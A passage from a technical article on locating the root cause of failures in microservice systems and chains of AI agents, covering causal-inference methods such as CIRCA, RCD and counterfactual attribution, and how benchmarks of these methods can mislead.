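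By the time the engineers found this, the temporary change had expired and the problem had gone. They could still work out the cause because they had records from inside the service, and the team that owned the component could explain how the setting had expanded. If an outside company had run that service, the engineers would have known only that it was slow.

### When there is only one failed run

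Suppose an investigator has one failed run and nothing to compare it with. Every service or agent on its route has ef = 1, nf = 0 and ep = 0, so they all score 1/√(1 × 1) = 1 and tie. Adding a successful run that took the same route lowers every score to 1/√2, or 0.71, but they still tie. Critical-path analysis is less affected, since one trace shows where the time went, but the investigator would not know that E normally takes 50 ms.

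More runs may not help find the faulty agent in a chain, because they may all take the same route. Every travel booking passes through the same four agents, so if 100 of 1,000 bookings go wrong, all four score 0.32, just as A did.

Ge and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring actions instead of whole agents. Their tool, FAMAS, reruns the failed task 20 times, and a language model reduces each log to a list of which agent did what and with what result. Because agents behave unpredictably, different runs include different web searches, for example, which supplies the variation that a fixed chain of agents lacks. The tool also needs to know whether each run succeeded. It took an average of 105 minutes per failure, almost all of it for running the tasks and converting the logs.

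*Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, applies this kind of comparison to the written instructions that guide coding agents. Ge, Xie and colleagues repeat each task because one failed run cannot show whether the instructions were faulty or the agent made an unlucky choice. Even in successful runs, they count an action as evidence of a fault if it caused an error from which the agent later recovered.

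### Faults that leave latency and error codes unchanged

These methods all need failed requests to be marked as abnormal before they can rank services. In microservices, latency is a fairly good signal. *Failure Diagnosis in Microservice Systems* notes that many other kinds of fault eventually lengthen response times too. Traces can also reveal an unusual route. TraceAnomaly, for example, trains a neural network on the response times and call paths of normal requests, so it can detect a request that skipped a service.

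None of these signals would catch the travel booking, so the program would put it in the normal group. If it put every wrong booking there, ef and nf would be zero for every agent, and the Ochiai score would be zero divided by zero.

Error messages in an agent's log can point to the wrong step. In an example from Ge and colleagues' 2025 work, a group of agents had to find a figure in a University of Leicester paper. They failed because one agent searched the web with an inaccurate description, but the log entry for that search looked unremarkable. A later step, in which an agent tried to read a file, left "Error" and "file not found" in the log, and a language model asked to find the cause blamed that step.

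If customers report wrong bookings, an investigator can supply the missing labels by marking those bookings as abnormal, then calculate the scores as before. All four agents will still tie unless the records show something that differs between correct and wrong bookings. Suppose vendor C recorded and shared both the month its agent was asked for and the month it searched, and the two differed in 95 of the 100 wrong bookings and in none of the correct ones. The mismatch would score 95/√(100 × 95), or about 0.97. It would also show that vendor C's agent, not vendor B's request, introduced the wrong month in those 95 cases.

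## Finding the faulty service by causal inference on metrics

Rankings based on routes cannot separate services that always appear in the same requests, but metrics sometimes can, because each service has its own reply times, memory use and error counts. *Causal Inference-Based Root Cause Analysis for Online Service Systems with Intervention Recognition* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes metrics as the most widely available monitoring data, usually recorded at a fixed interval such as once a minute. However, one fault can make many metrics abnormal at once. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect, offers a way to separate the metric where the trouble began from those affected by it.

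### Causal graphs and structural causal models

A causal graph is a diagram in which each point is a variable, such as a metric, and an arrow from X to Y means that X directly affects Y. The variables with arrows into Y are Y's parents. Most methods assume the graph has no loops.

A structural causal model adds a rule for each variable:

V_i = f_i(Pa(V_i), U_i)

Here Pa(V_i) denotes the parents of V_i. This is the mechanism Y = f(X, U) from earlier, with a separate f and U for each variable. Most methods also assume that the U terms are mutually independent.

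Take the kind of request in which E slowed from 50 to 250 ms while D stayed at 60 ms. Let each letter stand for a service's average reply time over one minute. B is off the critical path and drops out. Apart from small random variation, the rules are

C = 30 + D + E

A = 60 + C

D and E make no calls, so each simply varies around its normal time. The causal graph is

```
D ──┐
    ├──> C ──> A
E ──┘
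```

### A fault as an unplanned intervention

In causal inference, an intervention is a change to a variable's rule. A hard intervention fixes the variable at a set value, regardless of its parents' values. A soft intervention changes the rule but keeps the same parents. Interventions are usually deliberate, such as giving patients a drug in a trial, but Li and colleagues treat a fault as an unplanned intervention. In the example, E's rule used to produce about 50 ms and now produces about 250 ms, while the rules for D, C and A are unchanged.

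| Service | Normal (ms) | Today (ms) | Predicted today from its parents (ms) | Unexplained (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| E | 50 | 250 | 50 | 200 |
| C | 140 | 340 | 30 + 60 + 250 = 340 | 0 |
| A | 200 | 400 | 60 + 340 = 400 | 0 |

E, C and A all look abnormal beside their own histories. But C and A are exactly as slow as their parents predict, and only E departs from its prediction. Li and colleagues prove that this is the right thing to look for, provided that their assumptions hold:

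V_i is a root cause if and only if P_fault(V_i | Pa(V_i)) ≠ P_normal(V_i | Pa(V_i))

The distribution of a faulty variable changes even after accounting for its parents in the causal graph. In *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (2019), Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues had already proposed scoring how unexpected a variable's value is given the values of its parents.

The metric that has moved furthest from normal may be a symptom rather than the root cause. When a machine is near its limit, a small rise in processor use can cause an enormous rise in delay, and the delay will then look much more abnormal than its cause. Li, Chu and colleagues (2024), who wanted to find the gene behind a patient's disease, showed in *Root cause discovery via permutations and Cholesky decomposition* that ranking variables by their squared distance from normal, in standard deviations, generally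 cannot identify the root cause.

### Building the graph from known calls

The call graph provides much of the causal graph, but its arrows may have to be reversed, depending on the metric. If service C calls service E, the call graph has an arrow from C to E. For reply times, the causal arrow runs from E to C, because C waits for E. Traffic follows the direction of the calls, since more requests to C mean more calls to E. A causal graph that covers both metrics therefore needs an arrow from C's traffic to E's traffic and another from E's reply time to C's reply time.

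Li and colleagues turned this reasoning into general rules for their method, CIRCA. An operator first classifies every metric as traffic, errors, latency, or saturation, which covers the use of resources such as memory. Within a service, traffic affects the other three, saturation affects latency and errors, and latency affects errors. Between services, the caller's traffic affects the traffic of the service it calls, and the called service's latency and errors affect those of the caller. For an Oracle database, Li and colleagues identified the components and their calls from the official documentation and assigned 197 metrics to them, which produced a graph with 2,641 arrows. This takes some work, but operators need to classify the metrics only once for each type of system.

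Call-based rules can be wrong. *Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Microservices through Causal Discovery* (Ikram, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2022) points out that load on a called service slows the caller only if the caller waits for an answer. If C sent E a message and carried on working, a slow E would not delay C. The rules also miss some causal links. *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference* (Pham, Ha and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of services that never communicate but run on the same virtual machine.

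### How CIRCA tests each metric

With the graph in place, CIRCA fits a regression model for each metric, which learns from normal data to predict that metric from its parents. During the failure, CIRCA compares the prediction with the real value:

a(t) = |(v(t) − v̂(t)) − μ| / σ

Here v(t) is the value at time t, v̂(t) is the prediction, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the prediction errors in normal operation. The metric's score is the largest a(t) in the failure period. If E's normal prediction errors average zero with a standard deviation of 10 ms, an error of 200 ms gives E a score of 200/10 = 20. If C's normal errors also average zero, with a standard deviation of 5 ms, and C takes 342 ms when the model predicts 340 ms, C scores 2/5 = 0.4.

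The regression can only learn from conditions that have occurred. During one failure in a banking system, the number of "log file sync" waits, a kind of delay in an Oracle database, went above 1,000, far beyond anything in the normal data. The model could not reliably predict how other metrics should behave at that level, so healthy metrics further along the graph also got high scores.

CIRCA compensates by favouring causes over effects. If a metric scores at least 3, CIRCA adds the highest score among its children to its own. If a child scores below 3, the scores of that child's own children also count. In the banking failure, the database administrators had identified log file sync as the root cause. Its regression score was 1,638.8, while one of the metrics it affects scored 5,389.8. The adjustment raised log file sync to 7,028.6, ahead of all the others. The adjustment is a rule of thumb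 that does not follow from the criterion, and Li and colleagues say it needs checking on more real data.

### Learning the graph from data

When nobody knows the graph, researchers can try to infer it from the metrics, which is called causal discovery. Pham and colleagues describe the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, as probably the most popular method. It starts by connecting every pair of variables, then removes the connection between any two that are independent, either overall or when certain other variables are held fixed.

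In the example, A and E rise and fall together. But among minutes when C took the same time, knowing E does not help predict A, so the algorithm removes the connection between A and E. It removes the connection between A and D for the same reason, and the one between D and E because they are unrelated in normal operation. This leaves D–C, E–C and C–A.

The next step is to work out which way the arrows point. Among minutes with the same C, a slow D tends to go with a fast E, because the two must add up to roughly the same total. D and E are otherwise unrelated, and this pattern occurs only if both affect C, so the arrows run from D and E to C. The last arrow must run from C to A, because if A affected C instead, A would be unrelated to D and E.

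The direction of an effect cannot always be recovered. If C called only E, the graph would be E → C → A. The reverse chain, A → C → E, and a graph in which C affects both A and E would produce the same pattern of dependence. Caetano, Arone and Maciel (2026) explain in *Root Cause Analysis with Latent Confounders using Partial Ancestral Graphs* that algorithms of this type can narrow the possibilities only to an equivalence class, a set of graphs that all imply the same independences. Analysts can draw the class as one partial graph that omits the arrowheads on which its members disagree.

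### RCD: adding the failure as a variable

Ikram and colleagues noticed that finding a root cause does not require the whole graph. Their method, RCD, puts the normal and failure data into one table and adds a variable F, which is 0 for every normal row and 1 for every failure row. A variable X is healthy if it is independent of F given its parents:

X ⊥ F | Pa(X)

This means that once the parents' values are known, X does not depend on whether the system is in its failure period. It is CIRCA's criterion in a form that the PC algorithm can test. Because F stands for the failure itself, nothing in the system can cause it, so any remaining connection must be an arrow from F to a root cause. In the example, C's connection to F disappears once the algorithm accounts for D and E, and A's disappears once it accounts for C, leaving only F → E.

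The number of tests grows quickly with the number of variables, so RCD works in rounds. In each round, it divides the variables at random into small groups, looks for arrows from F within each group, and keeps only the variables whose change the rest of the group does not explain. Suppose the groups are {A, D} and {C, E}. RCD discards D because it has not changed, and keeps A because D does not explain A's change. It discards C because E explains C's change, and keeps E. In the next round, RCD compares A with E and discards A because E explains A's change too, which leaves E as the answer.

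RCD also skips every test that does not involve F. With 500 simulated variables, it took a little over 22 seconds to list the suspected root causes, while a version that learned the whole graph took more than 150 minutes. It needs no call graph and no operator to sort the metrics. Ikram and colleagues prove that RCD returns the true root causes if its independence tests are always correct and there are no hidden common causes. Real tests are sometimes wrong, especially on small samples. The simulated experiments used 10,000 samples from normal operation and 10,000 from the failure, and a failure would have to last almost a week to provide that many at one sample a minute.

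### Counterfactual attribution for a single slow request

Sometimes an investigator has only one bad request, so there is no failure distribution to compare with the normal one. Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues (2022), the same four researchers who proposed the 2019 score, developed a method for this case in *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers*. They ask the counterfactual question of how likely such a bad result would have been if a given component had behaved normally.

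They measure how extreme a result x is by the probability of a result at least as extreme:

S(x) = −log P(X ≥ x)

If only one request in 1,000 has a delay at least this long, the delay scores log 1,000, or about 6.9 in natural logarithms. The method then divides this score among the components. It recovers each component's random term U from the observed values, which requires a known causal graph and a rule that can be solved for U. If C took 340 ms, D 60 ms and E 250 ms, C's own work must have taken the remaining 30 ms.

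Next, the method replaces these terms with random draws from their normal distributions, one component at a time. Let P_I be the probability of a delay at least as long as the observed one after resetting the components in set I. The contribution of component j is then

C(j | I) = log(P_I / P_(I + j))

where I + j is the set I with j added. Suppose D takes 160 ms instead of 60 in one request in 10, and E takes 250 ms instead of 50 in one in 100. The two are independent, and today both happened at once, so A took 90 + 160 + 250 = 500 ms. Before any reset, the probability of reaching 500 ms is 1. Resetting D reduces it to 1/10, and resetting E as well reduces it to 1/1,000. D contributes log 10 and E contributes log 100, which are one-third and two-thirds of the total. C and A did nothing unusual and contribute nothing.

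The order of the resets made no difference in that example, but it often does. If A calls two equally slow services at the same time, resetting only one does not make A faster. A speeds up only after the second reset, so whichever service is reset second gets all the blame. Budhathoki and colleagues remove this arbitrariness with Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a shared payoff. They average each component's contribution over every possible order, which here gives each service half the blame. The contributions always add up to the score of the original outlier. Exact calculation takes minutes for up to a few dozen variables, and larger systems need an approximation from a sample of orders.

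Li and colleagues show that counterfactuals are not necessary for finding which rule changed, whereas Budhathoki and colleagues consider them unavoidable for explaining a single event. Both can be right because they address different questions. A single event can be attributed to a component whose rule hasn't changed. In the 500 ms request, D and E both followed their usual rules, but two rare delays happened to coincide.

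Attribution also depends heavily on the fitted model. Okati, Garrido Mejia and colleagues object in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* (2024) that attribution relies on regressions where there are hardly any data. *Robust Root Cause Diagnosis using In-Distribution Interventions* (2025) supports this objection with a theoretical analysis in which the error of counterfactual methods grows as the failure data move further from the normal data.

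### Bayesian Root Cause Discovery

A method that commits to one graph may blame the wrong service if the graph is wrong. Lee, Zhou and Kocaoglu (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Microservices via Bayesian Root Cause Discovery*, instead consider all the graphs that fit the normal data. They learn a partial graph before anything goes wrong, when data are plentiful, and use the failure data only to compare suspects. For a suspected root cause R, Bayes' rule gives

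P(R | data) = P(data | R) P(R) / Σ P(data | R′) P(R′)

where the sum covers every suspect R′. The term P(data | R) is itself an average over the possible graphs G:

P(data | R) = Σ P(data | G, R) P(G | R)

The method ranks a candidate highly if a fault there would make the failure data likely under plausible graphs. There may be far too many graphs to list, so the method samples them.

Lee and colleagues prove that the method is statistically consistent, meaning the probability it assigns to the true root causes approaches 1 as failure data accumulate. They also bound the error for a finite sample, and this bound shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. They say these are the first such guarantees for root-cause analysis that does not assume the rules take a particular form, such as straight-line relationships.

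The proof assumes that the estimated probabilities become accurate as data accumulate, that no single observation can carry unlimited weight, and that there are no hidden common causes. The method also requires knowing when the failure began. Consistency describes what happens as data keep growing, but one of the real test datasets, from a demonstration pet shop, has just five failure samples for about 40 metrics. The Bayesian approach is well suited to small samples because it can spread its probability over several possible causes, but the consistency guarantee doesn't ensure that the most probable one is correct in any particular case.

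### Hidden common causes

All the methods so far work best when anything that affects two or more metrics is itself measured. Caetano and colleagues give varying workload as an example of an influence that often goes unmonitored. If services D and E share a machine and an unrecorded backup job slows both, their metrics will differ from the predicted values, and the methods will report both services as faulty when neither is.

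A hidden cause can also mislead the analysis when it has not changed. Suppose large requests slow both E and C's own work, and nobody records request size. For every 10 ms that size adds to E's time, it adds 5 ms to C's own work. In normal data, C's total time therefore rises by 15 ms whenever E's rises by 10 ms, and the regression fits that ratio. Then a fault adds 200 ms to E while requests stay the same size. The regression predicts that C will rise by 300 ms, to 440 ms, but C rises by only 200 ms, to 340 ms, so it misses its prediction by 100 ms even though it is healthy.

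In a real outage of a cloud system, a queue had become stuck. RCD ranked the queue among the three most likely causes, but it ranked a cache that was not faulty first. Ikram and colleagues suspected that an unrecorded variable had affected both the queue and the cache.

Rahman, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conditional Independence*, show that failure data can sometimes settle whether a suspect such as C is really at fault. Suppose E is already known to be faulty, and record only whether each service is fast or slow. If the failure affects C only through E, then

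P(E fast, C fast | normal) + P(E fast, C slow | failure) ≤ 1

If both services are fast in 90% of normal minutes, hidden conditions that slow C while E is fast can be present at most 10% of the time. If E is fast and C is slow in 40% of the failure minutes, the two shares, 0.9 and 0.4, add up to 1.3. Hidden conditions cannot account for a sum above 1, so C's own rule must have changed. A sum below 1 leaves open whether C is faulty. Rahman and colleagues use neural networks to search for models that fit both periods, so they can apply many such constraints without working out each one by hand.

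When causes are hidden, the size of an effect may be impossible to calculate. Caetano and colleagues' method then computes upper and lower limits on the effect and ranks the suspects by how far these limits move between the normal and failure periods. *How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?* (Ghosh, Renooij and Kononova, 2026) describes the behaviour of Bayesian causal discovery with hidden common causes as poorly understood.

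### Unreliable baselines and small samples

The predictions depend on the quality of the normal data used to fit them. By default, CIRCA treats the two hours before the alarm as normal, except for the last ten minutes. If the alarm comes 30 minutes after the fault began, 20 minutes of faulty data end up in the baseline, and the regression fits them as if they were normal. A software release during the baseline period would also mix data that follow two different rules.

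Failure data are usually scarcer, since engineers try to end the failure as fast as they can. CIRCA's default failure window is ten minutes, so a metric sampled once a minute yields ten values. To work with so few, CIRCA tests each value separately instead of comparing two whole distributions. In the later version of *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge*, Orchard, Okati and colleagues (2025) note that investigators often have only a few samples from after the fault, or a single one, and call this a severe limitation for most methods.

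CIRCA's regression requires numerical data, while RCD's independence test requires categorical data. Continuous measurements such as latency therefore have to be grouped into bins before RCD can use them, which loses some detail.

### Several faults, faulty links and loops

The criterion allows for any number of faults, but small ones are easy to miss. Rahman and colleagues point out that a healthy metric downstream of a severe fault may shift more than a metric with a mild fault. Ranking metrics by the size of their shift will then put the healthy one first. Testing each metric against its parents helps in principle, but each additional candidate metric makes the tests less reliable on a small sample.

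A fault may also lie between two services. If the network between C and E adds 200 ms, E still takes 50 ms by its own measurements, but C takes 340 ms instead of the 140 ms predicted from its parents. The criterion therefore picks out C, although the connection is at fault. *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers Under Noisy Mechanisms* addresses this by scoring the connections as well as the components.

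Real systems also contain loops, which complicate the analysis. When E slows down, C may time out and retry, and the repeated calls slow E further. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda and Janzing, 2026) shows that the cause of a strong enough fault can still be narrowed to a short list if the relationships are linear and the disturbance spreads by the same rules as in normal operation. The list contains the true root causes and any of their parents that are in a loop with them.

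### What to measure when the output is text

Rahman and colleagues suggest that finding the faulty one in a group of AI agents can be treated as the same kind of problem. This requires choosing the variables. An agent's reply time, answer length and number of tools called are all numeric, but they would have looked normal in the travel booking, and the text itself has no mean or standard deviation.

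The outlier score of Budhathoki and colleagues also works on other kinds of data, because it can use any function that turns an observation into a number. For the booking, the useful variables are the month the customer asked for, the month vendor B's agent asked for, and the month of the fares that vendor C's agent returned. Each should match the one before it, so if the customer asked for June, the other two should also be June.

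| Where the mistake occurred | Customer asked for | Vendor B's agent asked for | Fares returned | Departs from prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor B's agent | June | July | July | Vendor B's request |
| Vendor C's agent | June | June | July | Vendor C's fares |

The criterion separates the two cases even when their routes are the same, but it needs vendor B's request, which the customer never sees. According to Li and colleagues, when a variable is missing from the middle of a graph, its rule merges with the rule of the variable after it. The customer would then have a single rule leading from their own request to the fares in the itinerary. A departure from that rule would show that one of the two vendors' agents had gone wrong, but not which one.

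Choosing the month as a variable is also easy only in hindsight, because the next mistake might be in the cabin class, the currency or the refund terms. Any part of the text that the chosen variables leave out can become a hidden common cause. For example, a customer's statement that the dates are flexible may affect both the fares vendor C returns and the itinerary vendor B builds from them.

An agent can also give a wrong answer when nothing has changed. If vendor C's agent has always returned the wrong month in 1% of cases, its mechanism includes that error rate, and a comparison of distributions will find no fault. Given the records, counterfactual attribution could still trace one wrong booking to a chance error in vendor C's agent. The customer may reasonably regard a constant 1% error rate as a defect, but methods that look for changes are not designed to find it.

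### What a silent model update does to the baseline

If vendor C replaces the model behind its agent without telling anyone, and the wrong bookings start at that moment, the update is the kind of unplanned intervention these methods are meant to detect. Vendor C's fares will follow vendor B's requests less reliably than before, and anyone with records of both the requests and the fares can see the change.

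If the update falls inside the baseline, the baseline includes the new model's errors, and the three-standard-deviation rule can miss the fault. Suppose the old model returned the wrong month in 1% of cases, the new one does so in 9%, and the baseline consists of 500 bookings from each. The baseline error rate is then 5%. If nine of 100 recent bookings are wrong, that is only about 1.8 standard deviations above the number expected at 5%, so the rule does not flag it. Measured against the old rate of 1%, the same nine errors would be about eight standard deviations above the expected number.

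A harmless update can cause the opposite error. If vendor C's new model only writes longer replies, and reply length is one of the variables, the agent's measurements will depart from their predicted values while the real fault is elsewhere. Two vendors may also rent the same model from one supplier, so an update to that model would change both vendors' agents at once. If nobody recorded the update, it would be a hidden common cause.

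A company that runs its own microservices records its releases, so it can start a new baseline after each one. A customer could do the same with a vendor's agent if every reply carried a version number that changed whenever the model or its instructions did. Without that number, the customer has to guess when the old baseline stopped being valid.

Ikram and colleagues report a similar case. A faulty update to a component run by AWS stopped a service in another company's system from processing requests, and the company's engineers found nothing wrong with the service. They had no metrics from inside the AWS component. RCD identified the disk space, error rate and memory use of the service that depended on that component, which showed the engineers where the trouble had entered their system. The travel customer could similarly hope to learn that the wrong month arrived with vendor B's itinerary.

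## How accurate root-cause methods are

To measure how often a method is right, researchers need failures with known causes, so they usually create the failures themselves, a practice called fault injection.

### How a test is built

The 2024 comparison by Pham and colleagues followed the usual procedure. They ran three open-source demonstration systems: Sock Shop, an online shop with 15 services; Online Boutique, another with 12; and Train Ticket, a booking system with 64. A program simulated 100 to 200 simultaneous users on each system. The researchers then introduced a fault, such as a memory leak or a slow network connection, into one service and recorded metrics from before and after. They used five kinds of fault in five services, with repeats, for a total of 125 failures per system.

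A method receives the telemetry and returns a ranked list of suspects. Its score is

Top@k = (failures with the faulty service in the first k places) / (all failures)

Top@1 is the share of failures in which the method ranks the faulty service first. Pham and colleagues report Avg@5, a more lenient measure that averages Top@1 through Top@5. A method that always ranked the faulty service second would have a Top@1 of 0 but an Avg@5 of 0.8.

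Scores also depend on the number of candidates. Ranking n services at random would give a Top@k of k/n, so with 12 services the Top@1 would be 0.08 and the Avg@5 would be 0.25. Pham and colleagues tested random ranking on Online Boutique, and it scored between 0.24 and 0.26. In the travel booking, which has only four agents, a random guess would be right 25% of the time.

The testers know the root cause only because they injected the fault themselves. After a real outage, engineers have to work out the cause, as AWS's did, and they may get it wrong. Tests therefore cover only faults that a tool can inject, usually one at a time in an otherwise healthy system.

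The testers also know exactly when the fault began, and several methods rely on that time. When Pham and colleagues gave CIRCA the exact time, its Avg@5 on Train Ticket was between 0.57 and 0.93, depending on the kind of fault. When they gave it a time 60 seconds late, it scored 0.10 or less. An operator relying on an alarm that goes off a minute after the fault begins would also give CIRCA a late time.

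### Twenty-one methods compared

Pham and colleagues tested 21 methods, and none was best in every test. Most of those that learn a causal graph and then search it did about as well as random guessing. CIRCA, RCD, CausalRCA, NSigma and BARO did better. NSigma and BARO don't build a causal graph. They rank metrics by how far each has moved from its normal range, which in theory can rank a symptom above its cause, but it worked very well in these tests. On Train Ticket, BARO scored 0.66 to 0.96, while RCD scored 0.01 to 0.31.

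That result calls for caution for two reasons. Pham and colleagues had no call graph to give CIRCA, so they used the PC algorithm to learn one from the data, and CIRCA might do better with the graph its designers intended. They had also designed BARO themselves. Pham later built RCAEval from the datasets used to test BARO and other methods of Pham's, and it is now a common collection of test failures from the same three systems.

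Simulated data was a poor guide to a method's accuracy, because scores varied widely with the simulator. RCD scored 0.89 on data from its own designers' simulator but 0.28 on data from the one CIRCA's designers wrote. BARO scored 0.22 on the first and 0.92 on the second.

### Counting alerts

A high score may only mean that the test was easy. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*, checked this with a deliberately crude method, SimpleRCA. It raises an alert when a metric goes above a threshold such as three standard deviations, when a service's slowest requests take several times longer than normal, or when words such as "ERROR" become frequent in its logs. It then blames the service with the most alerts. Fang and colleagues set its results beside those of published methods on 11 existing datasets, including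 these:

| Dataset | Published method | Top@1, published method | Top@1, SimpleRCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCAEval, third release (RE3), Train Ticket | BARO | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| RCAEval, second release (RE2), Train Ticket | BARO | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Nezha, Train Ticket | Nezha | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Nezha, Online Boutique | Nezha | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| AIOps-2021 | ART | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Eadro, Train Ticket | Eadro | 0.99 | 0.81 |
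| Eadro, SocialNetwork | Eadro | 0.97 | 0.83 |

SimpleRCA did better on seven of the 11 datasets. It lost clearly on the two Eadro datasets, where the published method learns from past failures. Fang and colleagues attribute that method's high scores largely to test failures that closely resembled its training failures. Six of SimpleRCA's seven wins were over BARO, which uses only metrics and has a particular weakness on some of this data, so the comparison probably makes SimpleRCA look somewhat better than it is.

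To see why counting alerts worked, Fang and colleagues sorted 737 existing test failures by which services showed strong symptoms, such as a relevant metric or error count at more than twice its normal average. In 68% of the failures, only the service with the injected fault showed strong symptoms, so the answer was obvious. In another 18%, no service did, so there was little to go on. These 86% of failures don't test whether a method can trace a problem back through several services. Only the remaining 14% had stronger symptoms somewhere other than the faulty service, as when A and C look slow because of E.

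### A harder set of failures

Fang and colleagues then built a harder test on a version of Train Ticket with 50 services. They injected 31 types of fault, from killed programs to altered replies. Each time, they let the system warm up for four minutes, recorded four minutes of normal operation and four of failure, and then reinstalled everything so that one fault could not affect the next. They kept a failure only if users would have noticed a drop in the success rate or a longer delay. Of 9,152 injections, 1,430 passed. Some of the others were too weak to matter, and some were in code that no request ran.

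On these 1,430 failures, 11 published methods had an average Top@1 of 0.21. The best were MicroRCA at 0.37 and BARO at 0.36. MicroRank, which weights requests with PageRank, scored 0.04. Some methods were also slow. CausalRCA took more than 15 minutes on average to process eight minutes of data.

SimpleRCA's Top@1 fell to 0.28, still higher than seven of the 11. Its Top@5 was 0.80, the highest of all, compared with 0.10 for random guessing. Engineers with time to check five services would have found the fault in four out of five failures just by counting alerts, so a low Top@1 is less of a problem for them.

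The averages hide large differences between kinds of fault. Fang and colleagues scored the methods by mean reciprocal rank, which gives a method 1 point for ranking the faulty service first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, then averages the points. BARO scored 0.87 on killed containers (the packages in which services run) and 0.95 on programs running short of memory. ShapleyIQ, which uses Shapley values to divide the delay among services, scored above 0.97 on delayed requests and replies. But no method scored above 0.40 when the network corrupted data, and almost all scored close to zero when a service's clock was wrong or when address look-ups returned random results.

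The average therefore depends on the mix of faults. Fang and colleagues injected many more faults into program code than into whole containers, because code has more places to inject them, and they acknowledge that their mix may not match the one in production.

### Missing and misleading telemetry

For 262 failures, at least ten of the 12 methods, SimpleRCA included, did not find the cause. Fang and colleagues reviewed these cases by hand and attributed many of the missed diagnoses to "observability blind spots", where the telemetry needed to find the cause was missing or contradictory.

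Sometimes a fault stops the telemetry. For example, a killed service sends no more spans or error messages, so a method that looks for an increase in such events classifies the service as healthy. In other cases the fault was in a component that nobody monitored, such as a database. Fang and colleagues left some of these unmonitored on purpose, because companies often do. The telemetry can also be contradictory, for example when a service logs an error but marks the same request as successful in the trace.

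All three could happen in a chain of agents. An opaque hop is an unmonitored component by design. Vendor C's agent marked its task "completed" while returning the wrong fares. If its log had recorded a mismatch in the months, the log would have contradicted the task's status, as in the last of the three cases.

### The same methods on other data

A benchmark score can also change for reasons that have little to do with the method. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, reran 16 methods on three families of public tests. One was RCAEval. Another was PetShop, which has latency and availability problems under four patterns of traffic. The third was OpenRCA, which asks for the component at fault, the reason and the time. These are some of their Top@1 scores, with dashes where a method did not run:

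| Method | RCAEval RE1, Online Boutique | RCAEval RE1, Train Ticket | RCAEval RE2, Train Ticket | PetShop, high traffic | PetShop, low traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARO | 0.736 | 0.560 | 0.667 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| CIRCA | 0.672 | 0.328 | 0.544 | 0.269 | 0.385 |
| RCD | 0.541 | 0.088 | – | 0.000 | 0.346 |
| Counterfactual attribution | – | – | – | 0.308 | 0.154 |
| TraceRCA | – | – | 0.533 | – | – |
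| MicroRank | – | – | 0.122 | – | – |
| Largest deviation from normal | 0.504 | 0.424 | 0.411 | 0.077 | 0.192 |
| Ranked correlation | – | – | – | 0.731 | 0.577 |

The last two rows are simple rules. The first picks the metric that has moved the most standard deviations from normal, and the second is a baseline that comes with PetShop. On PetShop, ranked correlation beat every published method in both of these scenarios, though each scenario has only 26 failures. On the second release of RCAEval's Sock Shop data, a threshold rule scored 0.944, compared with 0.778 for CIRCA, the best published method.

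BARO's Top@1 on Online Boutique fell from 0.736 on the first release of the data to 0.144 on the second. The second release added disk activity, and BARO ranked the disk activity of the application's database first in 77 of 90 failures, whatever the real fault was. The true cause was still among its top three candidates 88% of the time. An operator who starts recording one more kind of metric could see the same drop, even if the system and the method don't change.

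Accuracy scores should also count the runs in which a method crashes, since a crash is as useless as a wrong answer to an engineer during an outage. RCAEval's published Top@1 for TraceRCA on the second release of Train Ticket is 0.66. Hu and colleagues found that TraceRCA had crashed on 17 of the 90 failures and that they could reproduce RCAEval's figures only by leaving those out. TraceRCA got 48 right, which is 0.66 of the 73 it finished but 0.533 of all 90.

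Other problems produced no visible error. With a newer version of one software library, CausalRCA failed internally and returned the metrics in the order they appeared in the input file, which the scoring program graded like any other ranking. The first release of RCAEval also includes two versions of the Sock Shop metrics, one raw and one condensed. CIRCA led RCD by 32 percentage points on the condensed version but trailed it by 10 on the raw one.

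Some comparisons did hold up across systems. Hu and colleagues looked at 15 pairs of published methods in which one method's average lead was larger than how much that lead varied between systems. In 14 of them, the leader was ahead on every system in that family of tests. In six of eight pairs with a smaller lead, the other method was ahead on at least one system. Readers can seldom check such comparisons themselves. Hu and colleagues examined 23 papers on root-cause methods and could access the released material for 21. None of the 21 had released enough case-by-case results to recompute its main comparison.

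### Language models as investigators

In recent work, an AI agent investigates the failure by querying the telemetry, reading the results and deciding what to look at next. It is still looking for faults in ordinary services.

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, tested nine such agents on 500 failures drawn at random from the 1,430. With Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus as the language model, the agents' first answers were right for 42.6% to 79.6% of failures, depending on the agent. ThinkDepth.ai, a general research agent, reached 79.2% with that model and 90.0% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. All of these scores beat the previous best of 0.37.

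The general-purpose agents all did better than those designed for root-cause analysis. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the best agents' freedom to keep querying as evidence came in. The specialised agents followed a fixed plan, stopped early or worked only from data that another program had selected. *EviRCA* (2026) argues that such free exploration is costly and unstable, and uses an ordinary program to extract the evidence so that the language model only has to reason about it.

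Lu and colleagues' figures partly support this objection. The 90.0% result cost $4.64 per failure. They also ran ThinkDepth.ai five times on each of 400 failures from another system, using a third language model, ByteDance's Doubao. A single run was right 43.5% of the time, but at least one of the five was right for 62.3% of the failures, so the agent often gave different answers for the same failure. Prompts and tools that made it check its evidence raised single-run accuracy to 52.5%. The drop from 90.0% may be due to the system, the model or both. Train Ticket is open source, and Lu and colleagues note that it may have been in the models' training data.

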